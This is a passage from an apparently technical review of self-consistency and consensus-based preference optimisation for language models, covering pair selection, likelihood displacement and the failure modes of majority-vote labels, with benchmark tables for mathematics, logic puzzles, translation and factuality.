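| μ | 48.2% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% |

Training worked best when the rejected response was bad but not an extreme outlier. Results were much worse when the rejected response was almost as good as the chosen one, though the model still improved on its initial 23.8%.

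Xiao and colleagues attribute the poor result for pairs with the lowest-scoring answer to overfitting, because those pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best win rate. They also argue mathematically that the gap between the highest and lowest scores grows with the number of samples, and that a large gap saturates the sigmoid in the DPO loss, leaving little to learn from. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the sigmoid acts on the policy's probability ratios, not the reward model's scores, and those ratios start at one for every pair.

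In practice, they recommend choosing the best of all the samples and rejecting the worst of five random ones, which they describe as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The difference hardly matters, because the table shows similar results anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ.

The same arithmetic suggests that extreme scores are less of a problem for ScPO. If scores followed a bell curve, the lowest of 400 would on average be about three standard deviations below the mean, but the lowest of eight would be only about 1.4 below it. Votes don't follow a bell curve, so this is a rough guide at best.

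Semantic voting draws a large sample, but it filters out the outliers before choosing a pair, so the rejected response is only the least typical member of the largest group. Jiang and colleagues also tried taking the chosen response from that group and the rejected one from the smallest, without using the similarity scores, and the resulting models were consistently worse. The chosen response also no longer had to be the most typical one, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of changing the rejected response.

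A further possibility is to judge the two responses together. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, start from the observation that two responses can differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or layout, and that DPO may teach the model those differences too. They give each possible pair the score

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1},$$

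where r_Δ is the difference between the two ArmoRM scores, e_Δ is the number of token edits needed to turn one response into the other, and p_Δ is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. The score is high when a large difference in quality comes with few other differences.

With five responses per prompt, Huang and Goyal replaced the usual pairing of best and worst with the pair that had the highest DCRM. This raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-3.2 1B from 22.8% to 24.8%. For Llama-2 7B the rate stayed at 22.4%, perhaps because that model's responses were already very similar. A clear difference in quality matters far more than closeness. When they ignored quality and took the two closest responses, Llama-2 7B reached only 14.8%, not far above the 12.6% it scored before training.

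Both studies used general chat prompts and scored responses with a reward model trained on human judgements. ScPO uses the vote margin instead of reward-model scores, and its questions have a single correct answer. The two studies' results are therefore only indirect evidence about consensus pairs.

### When both responses become less probable

Closeness between the two answers can also do harm. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases where DPO lowers the probability of the chosen response along with that of the rejected one. They called this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to some other response. This is harmless if that response has the same meaning as the chosen one, but in their simplest experiment the probability often went to a response with the opposite meaning.

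In one experiment, researchers asked small models to reply to a statement with one word showing whether they agreed. They then used DPO to train each model on a single prompt, with "No" as the chosen word and "Never" as the rejected one. For OLMo-1B, the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with an internal vector computed from the text so far. DPO shifts the internal vector in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens have similar meanings, the subtraction cancels much of what their vectors share, and the remainder may point towards something else.

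Here is an invented example with two-number vectors, in which the first number stands for how negative a word is. "No" is (2, 1), "Never" is (3, −1) and "Yes" is (−2, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2). Shifting the internal vector by half of this has the following effect:

| Word | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 60% | 28.6% |
| Never | −2.5 | 20% | 0.8% |
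| Yes | +2 | 20% | 70.6% |

The DPO loss has fallen because "No" is now about 37 times as probable as "Never", up from three times before, but the model will usually answer "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the effect. If h_w is the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in the chosen response, and h_l is the same sum for the rejected one, then

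$$\text{CHES} = h_w\cdot h_l - \lVert h_w\rVert^2.$$

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response to lose probability in the first training step, with internal vectors in place of gradients. They ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs with different CHES scores. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Edit distance did not predict these changes. The advice to prefer close pairs may be compatible with the warning against similar ones because Huang and Goyal's selected pairs were still more than 350 token edits apart on average, and edit distance is a poor measure of the similarity that causes displacement.

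Displacement can also make DPO weaken the behaviour it was meant to strengthen. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3 8B Instruct write two responses to each of a number of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train it to prefer refusing. The share of prompts it refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the pairs trained the model to prefer one refusal over another.

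In one run in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rose slowly before it declined, while the rejected response's fell throughout. Once a decline starts, it seems to last. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability during the first pass through the data lost more in each of the next three passes. An alternative loss function, which holds a response more tightly to the reference model once its probability has fallen, cut that figure to 4.21%.

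The risk may be especially high in mathematics. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several earlier studies found that DPO harms mathematical reasoning, and that only a few possible responses to a mathematical question are correct. If training lowers the probability of a correct solution, that probability is therefore likely to shift to an incorrect one.

None of these experiments used consensus pairs. Two solutions to the same problem often share their opening steps, so the pairs in ScPO could be similar in the way that causes harm. But the model can usually reach the most-voted answer by several routes. If one solution ending in 42 loses probability to another solution ending in 42, the model's answer doesn't change. The harm would come if probability shifted to an answer on neither side of the pair, such as 40.

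### What the likelihood term does

The likelihood term in ScPO's loss trains the model to give the chosen response a higher probability, regardless of the rejected one. Prasad and colleagues took the term from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), which used gold labels to pair correct solutions with incorrect ones. In that paper, one round of plain DPO raised Llama-2 70B's accuracy on GSM8K from 55.6% to 61.8%, while DPO with the likelihood term raised it to 73.1% on the same pairs. The chosen responses became less probable during plain DPO training but more probable when the term was included.

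Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone, which is the same as using only the likelihood term, reached 65.2%. It raised the probability of the rejected responses almost as much as that of the chosen ones, presumably because the two share so much text. The two terms are therefore complementary, since DPO widens the gap between the probabilities and the likelihood term keeps the chosen response's probability from falling.

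In ScPO the likelihood term is weak at first. It adds αw/|y_w| to the push along g_w, which for a 100-token response in the 5–2–1 example is 0.005, compared with 0.125 from DPO. But the DPO push fades as the gap between the responses widens, while the likelihood term's coefficient stays the same. The two are equal once the probability of the chosen response has risen by a factor of about 2,400 relative to that of the rejected one. Pang and colleagues used a smaller β of 0.1, which made the likelihood term five times stronger relative to DPO at the start, so their result may overstate what it contributes to ScPO. Prasad and colleagues tested the weights and the threshold but did not report a version without the likelihood term. Semantic voting uses plain DPO, without the likelihood term.

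Choosing better pairs may help more than correcting the loss. When Razin and colleagues added a likelihood term to the loss in their refusal training, the refusal rate rose instead of falling. It rose more when they used plain DPO on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores.

Keeping the chosen response probable does not protect all of the model's other abilities. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to handle questions about company filings, using a length-adjusted form of DPO with a likelihood term. The pairs were synthetic, and most of the rejected responses were shortened copies with the figures and dates removed. The chosen responses kept roughly their original probability, and more than 96% of the gap between chosen and rejected came from pushing the rejected ones down. Accuracy at extracting details from a filing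 barely changed, but accuracy at sorting questions into five categories, a task the pairs did not cover, fell by 30 points. Yuan did not train a version without the likelihood term, so the experiment does not show which part of the loss caused the drop.

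## How much do models improve?

The most detailed results are for mathematics, where two rounds of ScPO raised Llama-3 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 41% to 64%, almost the same as it reached with gold labels. Gains on translation, summarisation and open-ended questions were generally more modest, and several depended on an outside judge or metric. All the models were small, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and none went through more than three rounds.

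### Mathematics

Prasad and colleagues used the base version of Llama-3 8B, because the instruction-tuned version may already have seen the gold answers to GSM8K and MATH. They compared ScPO with three alternatives:

- supervised fine-tuning on majority answers, with no rejected responses, as Huang, Gu and colleagues had done with PaLM-540B
- DPO with a likelihood term on pairs ranked by the reward model ArmoRM
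- the same loss on pairs that gold labels had sorted into correct and incorrect.

The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly when the model gives a single answer by greedy decoding.

| Training | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 2 | MATH, round 1 | MATH, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.17 | – | 14.46 | – |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers | 53.53 | 56.71 | 16.78 | 16.96 |
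| Pairs ranked by ArmoRM | 48.67 | 50.11 | 18.06 | 18.08 |
| ScPO | 61.03 | 63.91 | 17.36 | 19.72 |
| Pairs from gold labels | 61.41 | 64.29 | 18.64 | 20.32 |
| ScPO with some gold labels | 63.61 | 66.64 | 19.88 | 20.48 |

Prasad and colleagues' table shows that two rounds of ScPO improved GSM8K accuracy by 22.74 points, with 19.86 from the first round and 2.88 from the second. In their text, they write that one round produced the whole gain.

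After two rounds, ScPO scored 0.38 points lower than the gold-label run on GSM8K, or about five questions out of 1,300, and 0.60 points lower on MATH. The comparison slightly favours ScPO because it also trained on questions written by a Llama model, while the gold-label run used only the original ones. The extra questions were especially important on MATH, where the model's answers rarely agreed. In the first round, only about 600 of the 6,700 original questions produced a consensus pair, while 2,700 produced a gold-label pair. The generated questions added another 1,200 consensus pairs.

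Generated questions also helped when gold labels were available. Combining gold labels for the original questions with votes for the generated ones (last row of the table) beat gold labels alone by 2.35 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.16 on MATH.

Fine-tuning on majority answers, which also selects its data by vote, scored 7.2 points lower than ScPO on GSM8K. Weighting the pairs by vote margin accounts for only about one point of this gap, so most of it probably comes from training against the rejected responses.

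Pairs ranked by ArmoRM gave the smallest gain on GSM8K, even though ArmoRM's developers had trained it on questions from both GSM8K and MATH. On MATH, the ArmoRM pairs gave a better result than ScPO after one round, but there were more than three times as many of them, and the second round added almost nothing.

Two rounds of ScPO raised Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy from 43.14% to 64.22% on GSM8K and from 15.70% to 23.20% on MATH, again beating both alternatives that used no gold labels. Training on ArmoRM's pairs came closer this time, reaching 60.04% on GSM8K.

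### Logic puzzles

For ZebraLogic, Prasad and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B. The benchmark has 1,000 test puzzles and no training set, so they built training pairs from the test puzzles, without using the solutions. "Cells" in the table is the percentage of entries in the puzzles' solution grids that the model got right.

| Model | All puzzles | Easy | Hard | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
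| Llama-3 8B before training | 11.6 | 40.0 | 0.4 | 39.1 |
| Pairs ranked by ArmoRM, round 1 | 11.3 | 37.9 | 1.0 | 42.1 |
| Fine-tuning on majority answers, round 2 | 16.8 | 53.6 | 2.5 | 46.9 |
| ScPO, round 1 | 17.0 | 54.3 | 2.5 | 47.6 |
| ScPO, round 2 | 18.1 | 58.2 | 2.5 | 45.2 |
| Llama-3 70B without this training | 17.2 | 52.1 | 3.6 | 42.9 |

Training on pairs ranked by ArmoRM did not help the model solve more puzzles. ArmoRM's training examples did not include puzzles like these, so it misranked tables more often than voting did, and DPO trained the model on those mistakes. Voting can rank answers without training on similar puzzles, as long as the model's errors are spread across different wrong answers.

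Roughly three quarters of the extra puzzles the model solved after ScPO were easy. After the second round, the model solved more puzzles but got fewer individual cells right, which is possible because a puzzle counts as solved only when the whole table is correct. The trained model, which had practised on the test questions, also overtook Llama-3 70B, a model almost nine times larger, but by only nine puzzles. Llama-3 70B remained better on hard puzzles.

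Rejected responses contributed less here than in mathematics. Fine-tuning on majority answers alone produced 5.2 of the 6.5 points that ScPO gained.

### Translation and summarisation

Jiang and colleagues tested semantic voting on six instruction-tuned models, three Llama and three Qwen. The models translated German, French, Russian and Spanish into English, and summarised news stories and medical articles. For comparison, they also trained the models with DPO on pairs selected using the model's own grades, and on pairs selected by entropy, where the preferred response was the one the model was most confident in.

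The table shows BLEU averaged over the four languages.

| Model | Before | Own grades | Entropy | Semantic voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.6 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 15.1 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3B | 7.1 | 4.0 | 12.0 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3B | 18.2 | 18.6 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 17.9 | 19.3 | 13.4 | 20.0 |
| Llama 8B | 21.9 | 16.4 | 10.9 | 22.3 |

Semantic voting raised every model's average score by 0.5 to 3.3 points. Llama 8B, the best translator before training, gained the least. Across both tasks, with two metrics for each, 64 of 66 scores rose, one stayed the same and one fell by 0.1. Jiang and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they report that their method beat the untrained model in every setting.

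Entropy was clearly better than semantic voting for Llama 3B. It raised the model's score for news summaries on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap with a human summary, from 7.2 to 20.7, while semantic voting raised it only to 9.2. Formatting may be part of the reason. The prompts told the models to put their answers in a marked box, and Jiang and colleagues normally excluded responses without one. In a separate test, they used these as the rejected responses. Llama 1B's average BLEU was then 6.9 rather than 5.1, but Qwen 1.5B's was 15.7 rather than 18.4. A weak model can evidently gain a lot from learning to format its answers, perhaps without translating any better. They did not run this test on Llama 3B, so it remains unclear why entropy did so well there.

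Both alternatives sometimes made models far worse. The entropy method halved Llama 8B's average BLEU score and cut Qwen 1.5B's ROUGE-L score on news from 13.5 to 1.6. Training Llama 8B on its own grades cut its score on the same task from 20.7 to 0.1. Semantic voting had no failures like these, and building its preference pairs took 0.1% to 5% of the time the other methods needed.

As with ZebraLogic, the models trained on the test inputs, though without the human translations or summaries. Jiang and colleagues therefore tried two of the trained models on older translation tests. Training raised Qwen 1.5B's average BLEU on these from 18.6 to 20.9 and Llama 1B's from 7.3 to 8.2. Most of the benefit carried over, although Llama 1B became worse at translating French.

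### Pairs ranked by minimum Bayes risk

Selecting a translation by minimum Bayes risk means generating many candidates every time. Yang and colleagues used DPO to try to get the same quality from a single translation. They produced it with beam search, which follows several partial translations at once and returns the most probable. Their main model was BLOOMZ, a multilingual model with 7.1 billion parameters. It translated between English and both Chinese and French, and the table averages its scores over six test sets.

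| | BLEURT (used to rank the pairs) | COMET | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation before DPO | 62.8 | 79.3 | 25.0 |
| Selection from 32 samples, no training | 67.3 | 81.1 | 22.8 |
| Single translation after DPO | 67.0 | 81.9 | 27.1 |

After DPO, a single translation from the model scored about as well on BLEURT as the best of 32 samples had before. The model's translations also scored higher on COMET and BLEU, which were not used to rank the pairs. It is therefore unlikely that the model just learned to produce what BLEURT scores highly, as it seemed to do when β was small. However, Yang and colleagues did not ask people to rate the translations, and Kovacs and colleagues later found that human raters often saw no improvement when a single metric was used to select the output.

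DPO made one of the models tested by Yang and colleagues worse. This was a version of BLOOMZ that had already been fine-tuned on human translations. Its BLEU score for translating French into English fell from 44.2 to 27.3 after DPO because it generated too much text. DPO was meant to teach the model to copy a selection rule, but applying that rule to the same model's samples without training had lowered BLEU only to 41.3.

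Wu and colleagues extended the approach to general instructions, using the judge model Prometheus in place of a translation metric. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B and 13B on 3,000 example conversations, then ran three rounds of DPO with 3,000 new prompts in each. For every prompt, Prometheus graded 12 responses against one another, and the best and worst formed a preference pair. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

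| | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 5.2% | 8.2% |
| Selection from 30 samples, no DPO | 10.0% | 13.6% |
| Three rounds, each response graded alone | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Three rounds, responses graded against one another | 8.9% | 15.3% |

Four volunteers compared answers from the 13B model before and after training. They preferred the trained model in 28 of 60 comparisons and the original in 6, with 26 draws. The sample is small, but it suggests that the improvement was not just an artefact of the automatic judge.

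Much of the improvement seems to depend on the judge. When Wu and colleagues ranked responses by word overlap instead of using Prometheus as the judge, DPO brought no substantial gains, and scores fell in the third round. Since agreement on wording was not enough, the models must have benefited from what Prometheus had learned about quality. Wu and colleagues also used Llama-3 8B Instruct to judge responses from their fine-tuned version of Llama-3 8B. This raised the model's MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 7.52, about the same as with Prometheus. They see this as a sign that self-improvement is possible, but the judge had been through Meta's full instruction tuning, unlike the model being trained.

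The models improved mostly in writing. On AlpacaEval's mathematics questions, the 7B model performed about the same as before and the 13B model got worse. Wu and colleagues point out that only about 0.1% of the training prompts involved mathematics.

### Factual claims

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) used agreement to reduce factual errors in short biographies and answers to medical questions. GPT-3.5 split each response into separate claims and turned each claim into a question. Llama-1 7B then answered each question 20 times, and the share of its most common answer became the claim's score. The response with the higher average score became the preferred one.

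This score differs from the other consensus scores because the most common answer doesn't have to match the claim. If a biography calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist, and 19 of 20 answers to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" are "the cello", the false claim still scores 0.95. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, so it favours responses about subjects on which the model's answers rarely vary.

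For comparison, Tian and colleagues also built pairs by checking the claims against Wikipedia. The table shows the percentage of claims that were correct according to the same Wikipedia check.

| Model and task | Before DPO | DPO on agreement | DPO on Wikipedia checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, biographies | 56.8 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama-1 7B, medical | 63.0 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 70.1 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
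| Llama-2 7B, medical | 63.5 | 70.4 | 78.3 |

Ranking answers by agreement worked nearly as well as ranking them using Wikipedia on biographies, but less well on medicine. The percentages don't reflect changes in how much the models wrote. Llama-1's incorrect claims per biography fell from 12.2 to 2.9, but its correct claims also fell, from 13.8 to 10.6, so part of the improvement came from leaving things out. In its medical answers, incorrect claims rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.9. Llama-2 was not strictly trained on its own answers, because the 20 answers always came from Llama-1.

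Human fact-checkers confirmed that training on the Wikipedia checks made Llama-1 more accurate, but they did not assess the models trained on agreement. In *FLAME* (2024), a later study of factuality training, DPO on factuality preferences also made answers more truthful on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Pairs chosen for general quality had no consistent effect on that test. After Wu and colleagues' three rounds, the 7B model's score rose by one point and the 13B model's fell by one.

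### Single answers and majority answers

Training can make a model's single answers more accurate without improving its most common answers. If a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, the majority answer over many samples will nearly always be right already. Training that raises the 60% to 90% therefore improves single answers but leaves the majority answer unchanged. Looking at majority accuracy as well helps show whether the model can now solve questions it couldn't before. For ScPO, this is the accuracy of the most common answer among eight samples.

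| | Before | ScPO, round 1 | ScPO, round 2 | Gold labels, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, GSM8K, single | 41.17 | 61.03 | 63.91 | 64.29 |
| Llama-3, GSM8K, majority | 51.80 | 71.49 | 71.11 | 72.56 |
| Llama-3, MATH, single | 14.46 | 17.36 | 19.72 | 20.32 |
| Llama-3, MATH, majority | 18.20 | 25.70 | 24.58 | 26.88 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K, single | 43.14 | 61.64 | 64.22 | 65.50 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K, majority | 59.59 | 71.95 | 75.13 | 79.61 |
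| Llama-3.1, MATH, single | 15.70 | 19.38 | 23.20 | 22.86 |
| Llama-3.1, MATH, majority | 24.62 | 27.74 | 30.10 | 32.30 |

In the second round, Llama-3's single answers improved on both data sets, while its majority answers did not. Prasad and colleagues suggest that voting helps less once a model has learned to be consistent. That round seems mainly to have brought single answers closer to the accuracy the model already reached by voting. A third round raised single-answer accuracy by only 0.3 points on GSM8K and less than 0.1 on MATH.

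The first round did more than this, raising majority accuracy on GSM8K by almost 20 points. (The size of the increase is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the starting figure as 58.80% instead of 51.80%.) But much of that increase didn't depend on consensus labels, since one round of training on ArmoRM's pairs raised majority accuracy to 69.98%, close to ScPO's 71.49%. ScPO's advantage was mainly in single answers, where it was 12 points more accurate. Some of the gain the two methods shared may have come from learning to lay out a solution and finish with a readable answer, which a base model without instruction tuning often fails to do.

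Llama-3.1 was an exception to the plateau, as its majority accuracy kept rising in the second round. But majority accuracy can fall even when single-answer accuracy improves. When Llama-3.1 trained on majority answers without rejected responses, its second round raised single-answer accuracy on GSM8K from 48.75% to 52.39%, but majority accuracy fell from 65.71% to 60.42%.

The advantage of gold labels over ScPO is also clearer in majority accuracy than in single answers. For Llama-3.1 on GSM8K, gold labels lead by 4.5 points in majority accuracy and 1.3 in single answers. On MATH, ScPO is slightly ahead in single answers but 2.2 points behind in majority accuracy. This pattern is expected if consensus pairs mostly teach a model to give its usual answer more reliably, since gold labels can also correct that answer when it is wrong.

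Getting the benefit of a vote from a single answer is still useful because it takes less compute. After two rounds of ScPO, one answer from Llama-3 was more accurate on GSM8K than a vote over eight answers from the original model, and took about an eighth of the compute to generate.

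## What happens when the most common answer is wrong?

When the most common answer is wrong, a consensus pair either trains the model against the correct answer or teaches it to prefer one mistake to another. Drawing more samples helps only if the wrong answer was the most common by chance. If the model is more likely to produce the wrong answer than any other, the votes look the same as they would if that answer were correct. Detecting the mistake then requires other information, such as a second model or a gold label.

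### One pair, three possible truths

In the earlier example, five of eight responses end in 42, two in 40 and one in 17. ScPO chooses a response ending in 42 and rejects the one ending in 17, whatever the correct answer is.

- If 42 is correct, the pair helps, because it favours a correct response over a wrong one.
- If 17 is correct, the pair is inverted, and trains the model away from the only correct response.
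- If 40 is correct, both responses are wrong, and the pair favours one wrong answer over another.

A pair of two wrong responses may look harmless, but probabilities have to add up to one. As a simplification, treat the model as picking directly among the three answers, with probabilities equal to their vote shares. Suppose that training doubles the probability of 42 relative to 40 and halves that of 17 relative to 40:

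| Answer | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 62.5% | 80% |
| 40 | 25% | 16% |
| 17 | 12.5% | 4% |

If 40 is correct, accuracy on this question falls from 25% to 16%, even though neither response in the pair ends in 40. In a real model, all the answers depend on the same parameters, so the probability of 40 could fall by more or less than this.

Prasad and colleagues measured a 57-point accuracy gap on MATH, which equals the share of helpful pairs minus the share of inverted ones. At most 21.5% of the pairs can therefore have been inverted. If none were, 43% contained two wrong responses.

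*When Self-Belief Misleads* gives a real case from reinforcement learning, in which a model had to work out how many games Ted lost. Four people played two-player games. Carl won five and lost none, James won four and lost two, Saif won one and lost six, and Ted won four. Each game has one winner and one loser, so 14 wins require 14 losses, and Ted lost six. Of the model's eight responses, two gave 3, two gave 4, one gave 10, one gave 6 and two gave no usable answer. The tie went to 3, so training rewarded two wrong responses and penalised the correct one. ScPO's threshold would have excluded this question because no answer had half of the votes.

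### Wrong majorities and sampling errors

A label can be wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong (a wrong majority) or because a different answer happened to be the most common in a small sample (a sampling error). *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* works out how the two combine when DPO trains on majority-vote pairs. Although the title refers to reinforcement learning, the paper's method uses DPO, with fresh responses and new pairs at every step.

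The analysis assumes that each question has only two possible answers. Let ρ be the probability that a single response is correct, and m the number of responses. B is 1 if the majority is wrong over unlimited samples, which here means that ρ is below one half, and 0 otherwise. V is the probability of a sampling error. The probability that the label is wrong is then

$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V).$$

If the model favours the correct answer, the label is wrong only when a sampling error occurs, so U = V. If it favours the wrong answer, the label is right only when a sampling error happens to overturn the majority, so U = 1 − V. The probability of a sampling error has an exponential bound:

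$$V \le e^{-2m\left(\rho-\frac12\right)^2}.$$

When single answers are right 60% of the time, the majority of nine samples is right 73% of the time. That falls to 27% when single answers are right 40% of the time. V is 27% in both cases.

| Samples | Majority right, ρ = 0.6 | Majority right, ρ = 0.4 | Upper bound on V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 98% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% | 84% |
| 41 | 90% | 10% | 44% |
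| 101 | 98% | 2% | 13% |

The bound is much higher than the true value, but it shows that sampling errors fall exponentially as m grows, and fall most slowly on questions where the model is nearly undecided. Halving the distance between ρ and one half quadruples the number of samples needed for the same bound.

Suppose ρ is 0.6 on 80% of questions and 0.4 on the rest. Nine samples per question give a wrong label 36% of the time, and 101 samples give one about 21% of the time. No number of samples can bring the figure below 20%, the share of questions with a wrong majority. The paper bounds the trained model's error by the sum of its training loss, the average label error, and a term that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces that last term but not the average label error.

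The analysis covers only questions with two possible answers, so one response in every pair is correct. It leaves out pairs in which both responses are wrong, such as 42 against 17 when the correct answer is 40. When a question has many possible answers, the most common one can have well under half of the votes. A sampling error may also replace one wrong answer with another, so the formula for U no longer holds exactly.

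### Smaller updates where the vote is split

Wrong majorities generally can't be identified without outside help, so the same researchers designed their remedy for sampling errors. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO (prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO), samples 32 responses to each question and builds eight pairs, each with one response that matches the pseudo-label and one that doesn't. It then weights the pairs according to the vote.

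Let ν be the value of the sigmoid in the DPO loss for a given pair. A high ν means that the model already favours the chosen response, relative to the reference model, and the size of the pair's update is proportional to 1 − ν. PC-Dr.DPO gives each pair a weight proportional to

$$\nu^{1/(2\kappa)},$$

where κ is the vote share of the most common answer. When κ is small the exponent is large, so most of the weight goes to pairs with a high ν, which need little updating. Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν equal to 0.8 and 0.2. Equal weights would give an average update of 0.5. With a vote share of 0.9, the weighted average is about 0.39, and with a vote share of 0.25 it is about 0.24.

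If all 32 responses agree, there is nothing to reject, so the method also saves those responses for later. If the label for that question then changes, it trains on the saved responses instead of the new pairs. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, this raised the final accuracy of Llama-3.2 3B from 56.3% to 58.4%. But the program doesn't check the saved answers, so it would also preserve a unanimous mistake.

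After the first step, PC-Dr.DPO chooses the label by adding up how much the responses giving each final answer gained in log-probability in the previous update, then taking the answer with the highest total instead of the most votes. The main results are therefore not a pure test of majority voting. On AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, this method scored 45.8% with Qwen2.5 3B, compared with 44.6% for ordinary vote counting.

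The researchers tested five models on six sets of questions, training on the test questions without their answers. They compared PC-Dr.DPO with three reinforcement-learning methods, including TTRL, which rewards each response for matching the majority answer. PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best rival in 24 of 30 settings, counting 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed.

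| Model and test | Untrained | TTRL | PC-Dr.DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 11.1 | 19.1 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 39.5 | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GPQA | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 0.8 | collapsed | collapsed |
| Llama-3.2 3B, AIME 2025 | 0.3 | collapsed | collapsed |

Both collapses happened on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems that these two models almost never solved before training. For the Qwen model, nearly all the labels were wrong from the start, and its vote shares rose towards 100% while its accuracy fell to zero. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Qwen2.5 3B ended slightly below its untrained score, though the difference is less than two questions out of 198. PC-Dr.DPO improved on the untrained model in the other 27 settings, whereas TTRL collapsed or lost accuracy in seven.

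It is unclear how much of this comes from the weighting. The reference model is the model from before the current batch, so at the start of each batch ν is one half for every pair and all the weights are equal. The vote share can make a difference only in later steps on the same batch. Removing its influence lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on AMC, which is about three problems, and by one point on MATH-500.

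PC-Dr.DPO and ScPO offer little protection when most of a model's answers agree on the same mistake, because both make larger updates where agreement is high. This weighting is sensible for sampling errors, which mostly happen when the vote is close. But if the most common answer is wrong, ScPO gives a 7–1 vote for it three times the weight of a 4–2–2 vote.

### How correct answers disappear from the vote

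Training on a wrong label makes the correct answer less likely to appear in the next sample. In the simplified example, the correct answer, 17, fell from 12.5% to 4% of responses, so the chance that at least one of eight new responses ends in 17 fell from 66% to 28%. If 17 never appears, no rule for ranking the responses can choose it.

The AIME scores for PC-Dr.DPO suggest that something like this happens with DPO. Each score is an average over 32 responses to each of 30 problems. Of the eight runs that didn't collapse, seven ended with scores that are multiples of 1/30, such as 13.3% and 20.0%, while none of the scores before training were. The most likely explanation is that, after training, the model got each problem either right every time or wrong every time. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, went from 12.2% to 20.0% on AIME 2024, which would mean that it always solved six problems and never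 solved the other 24. Those 24 may include some that it had occasionally solved before training.

DPO can also make a model lose correct majority answers. After DPO, Llama-3.2 3B solved only about 90% of the MATH-500 problems on which its majority answer had previously been correct, although it also solved some new ones.

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual problems through reinforcement learning with majority-vote rewards. Across three models and two sets of mathematics problems, the models could solve 44.5% of the problems both before and after training. They got worse at another 21.6% and learned to solve only 0.7%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2 3B, was harmed most, getting worse on 53.8% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 0.8% for Qwen3 4B.

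Lin and colleagues also looked at the problems that Llama-3.2 3B failed at the end of training or had got worse on. Early in training, the correct answer won the vote in about 58% of steps, but by the final third it almost never did. Some decline was inevitable because they chose problems that ended badly, but the early figure shows that many of the correct answers had once led the vote.

The size of the damage is harder to establish. Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 63 percentage points on the problems where the model got worse. If it got worse on 53.8% of the problems, those losses alone should have lowered overall accuracy by about 34 points, and the reported changes on the other problems are far too small to offset that. Yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The problem-level figures and the overall score may come from different points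 in training.

One warning sign needs no gold labels. The flip rate is the share of problems on which the majority answer changes from one training step to the next. It rose early in training, while several answers were still competing, and fell sharply once one answer had taken over, before the model's accuracy visibly dropped. Lin and colleagues built a method around it called TTRL-Guard, which does three things:

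- It shrinks the reward on problems where the majority answer keeps changing.
- It gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes.
- It often skips problems where answers once competed but one now dominates.

TTRL-Guard's average accuracy was 2.1 to 5.1 points higher than TTRL's, depending on the model. It also cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2 3B got worse, from 60.2% to 28.0%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives 53.8% instead of 60.2%.) Lin and colleagues say the method works best when the model initially solves 30% to 70% of problems. When accuracy starts near zero, the model produces few correct answers for the method to preserve.

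### Mistakes that every sample repeats

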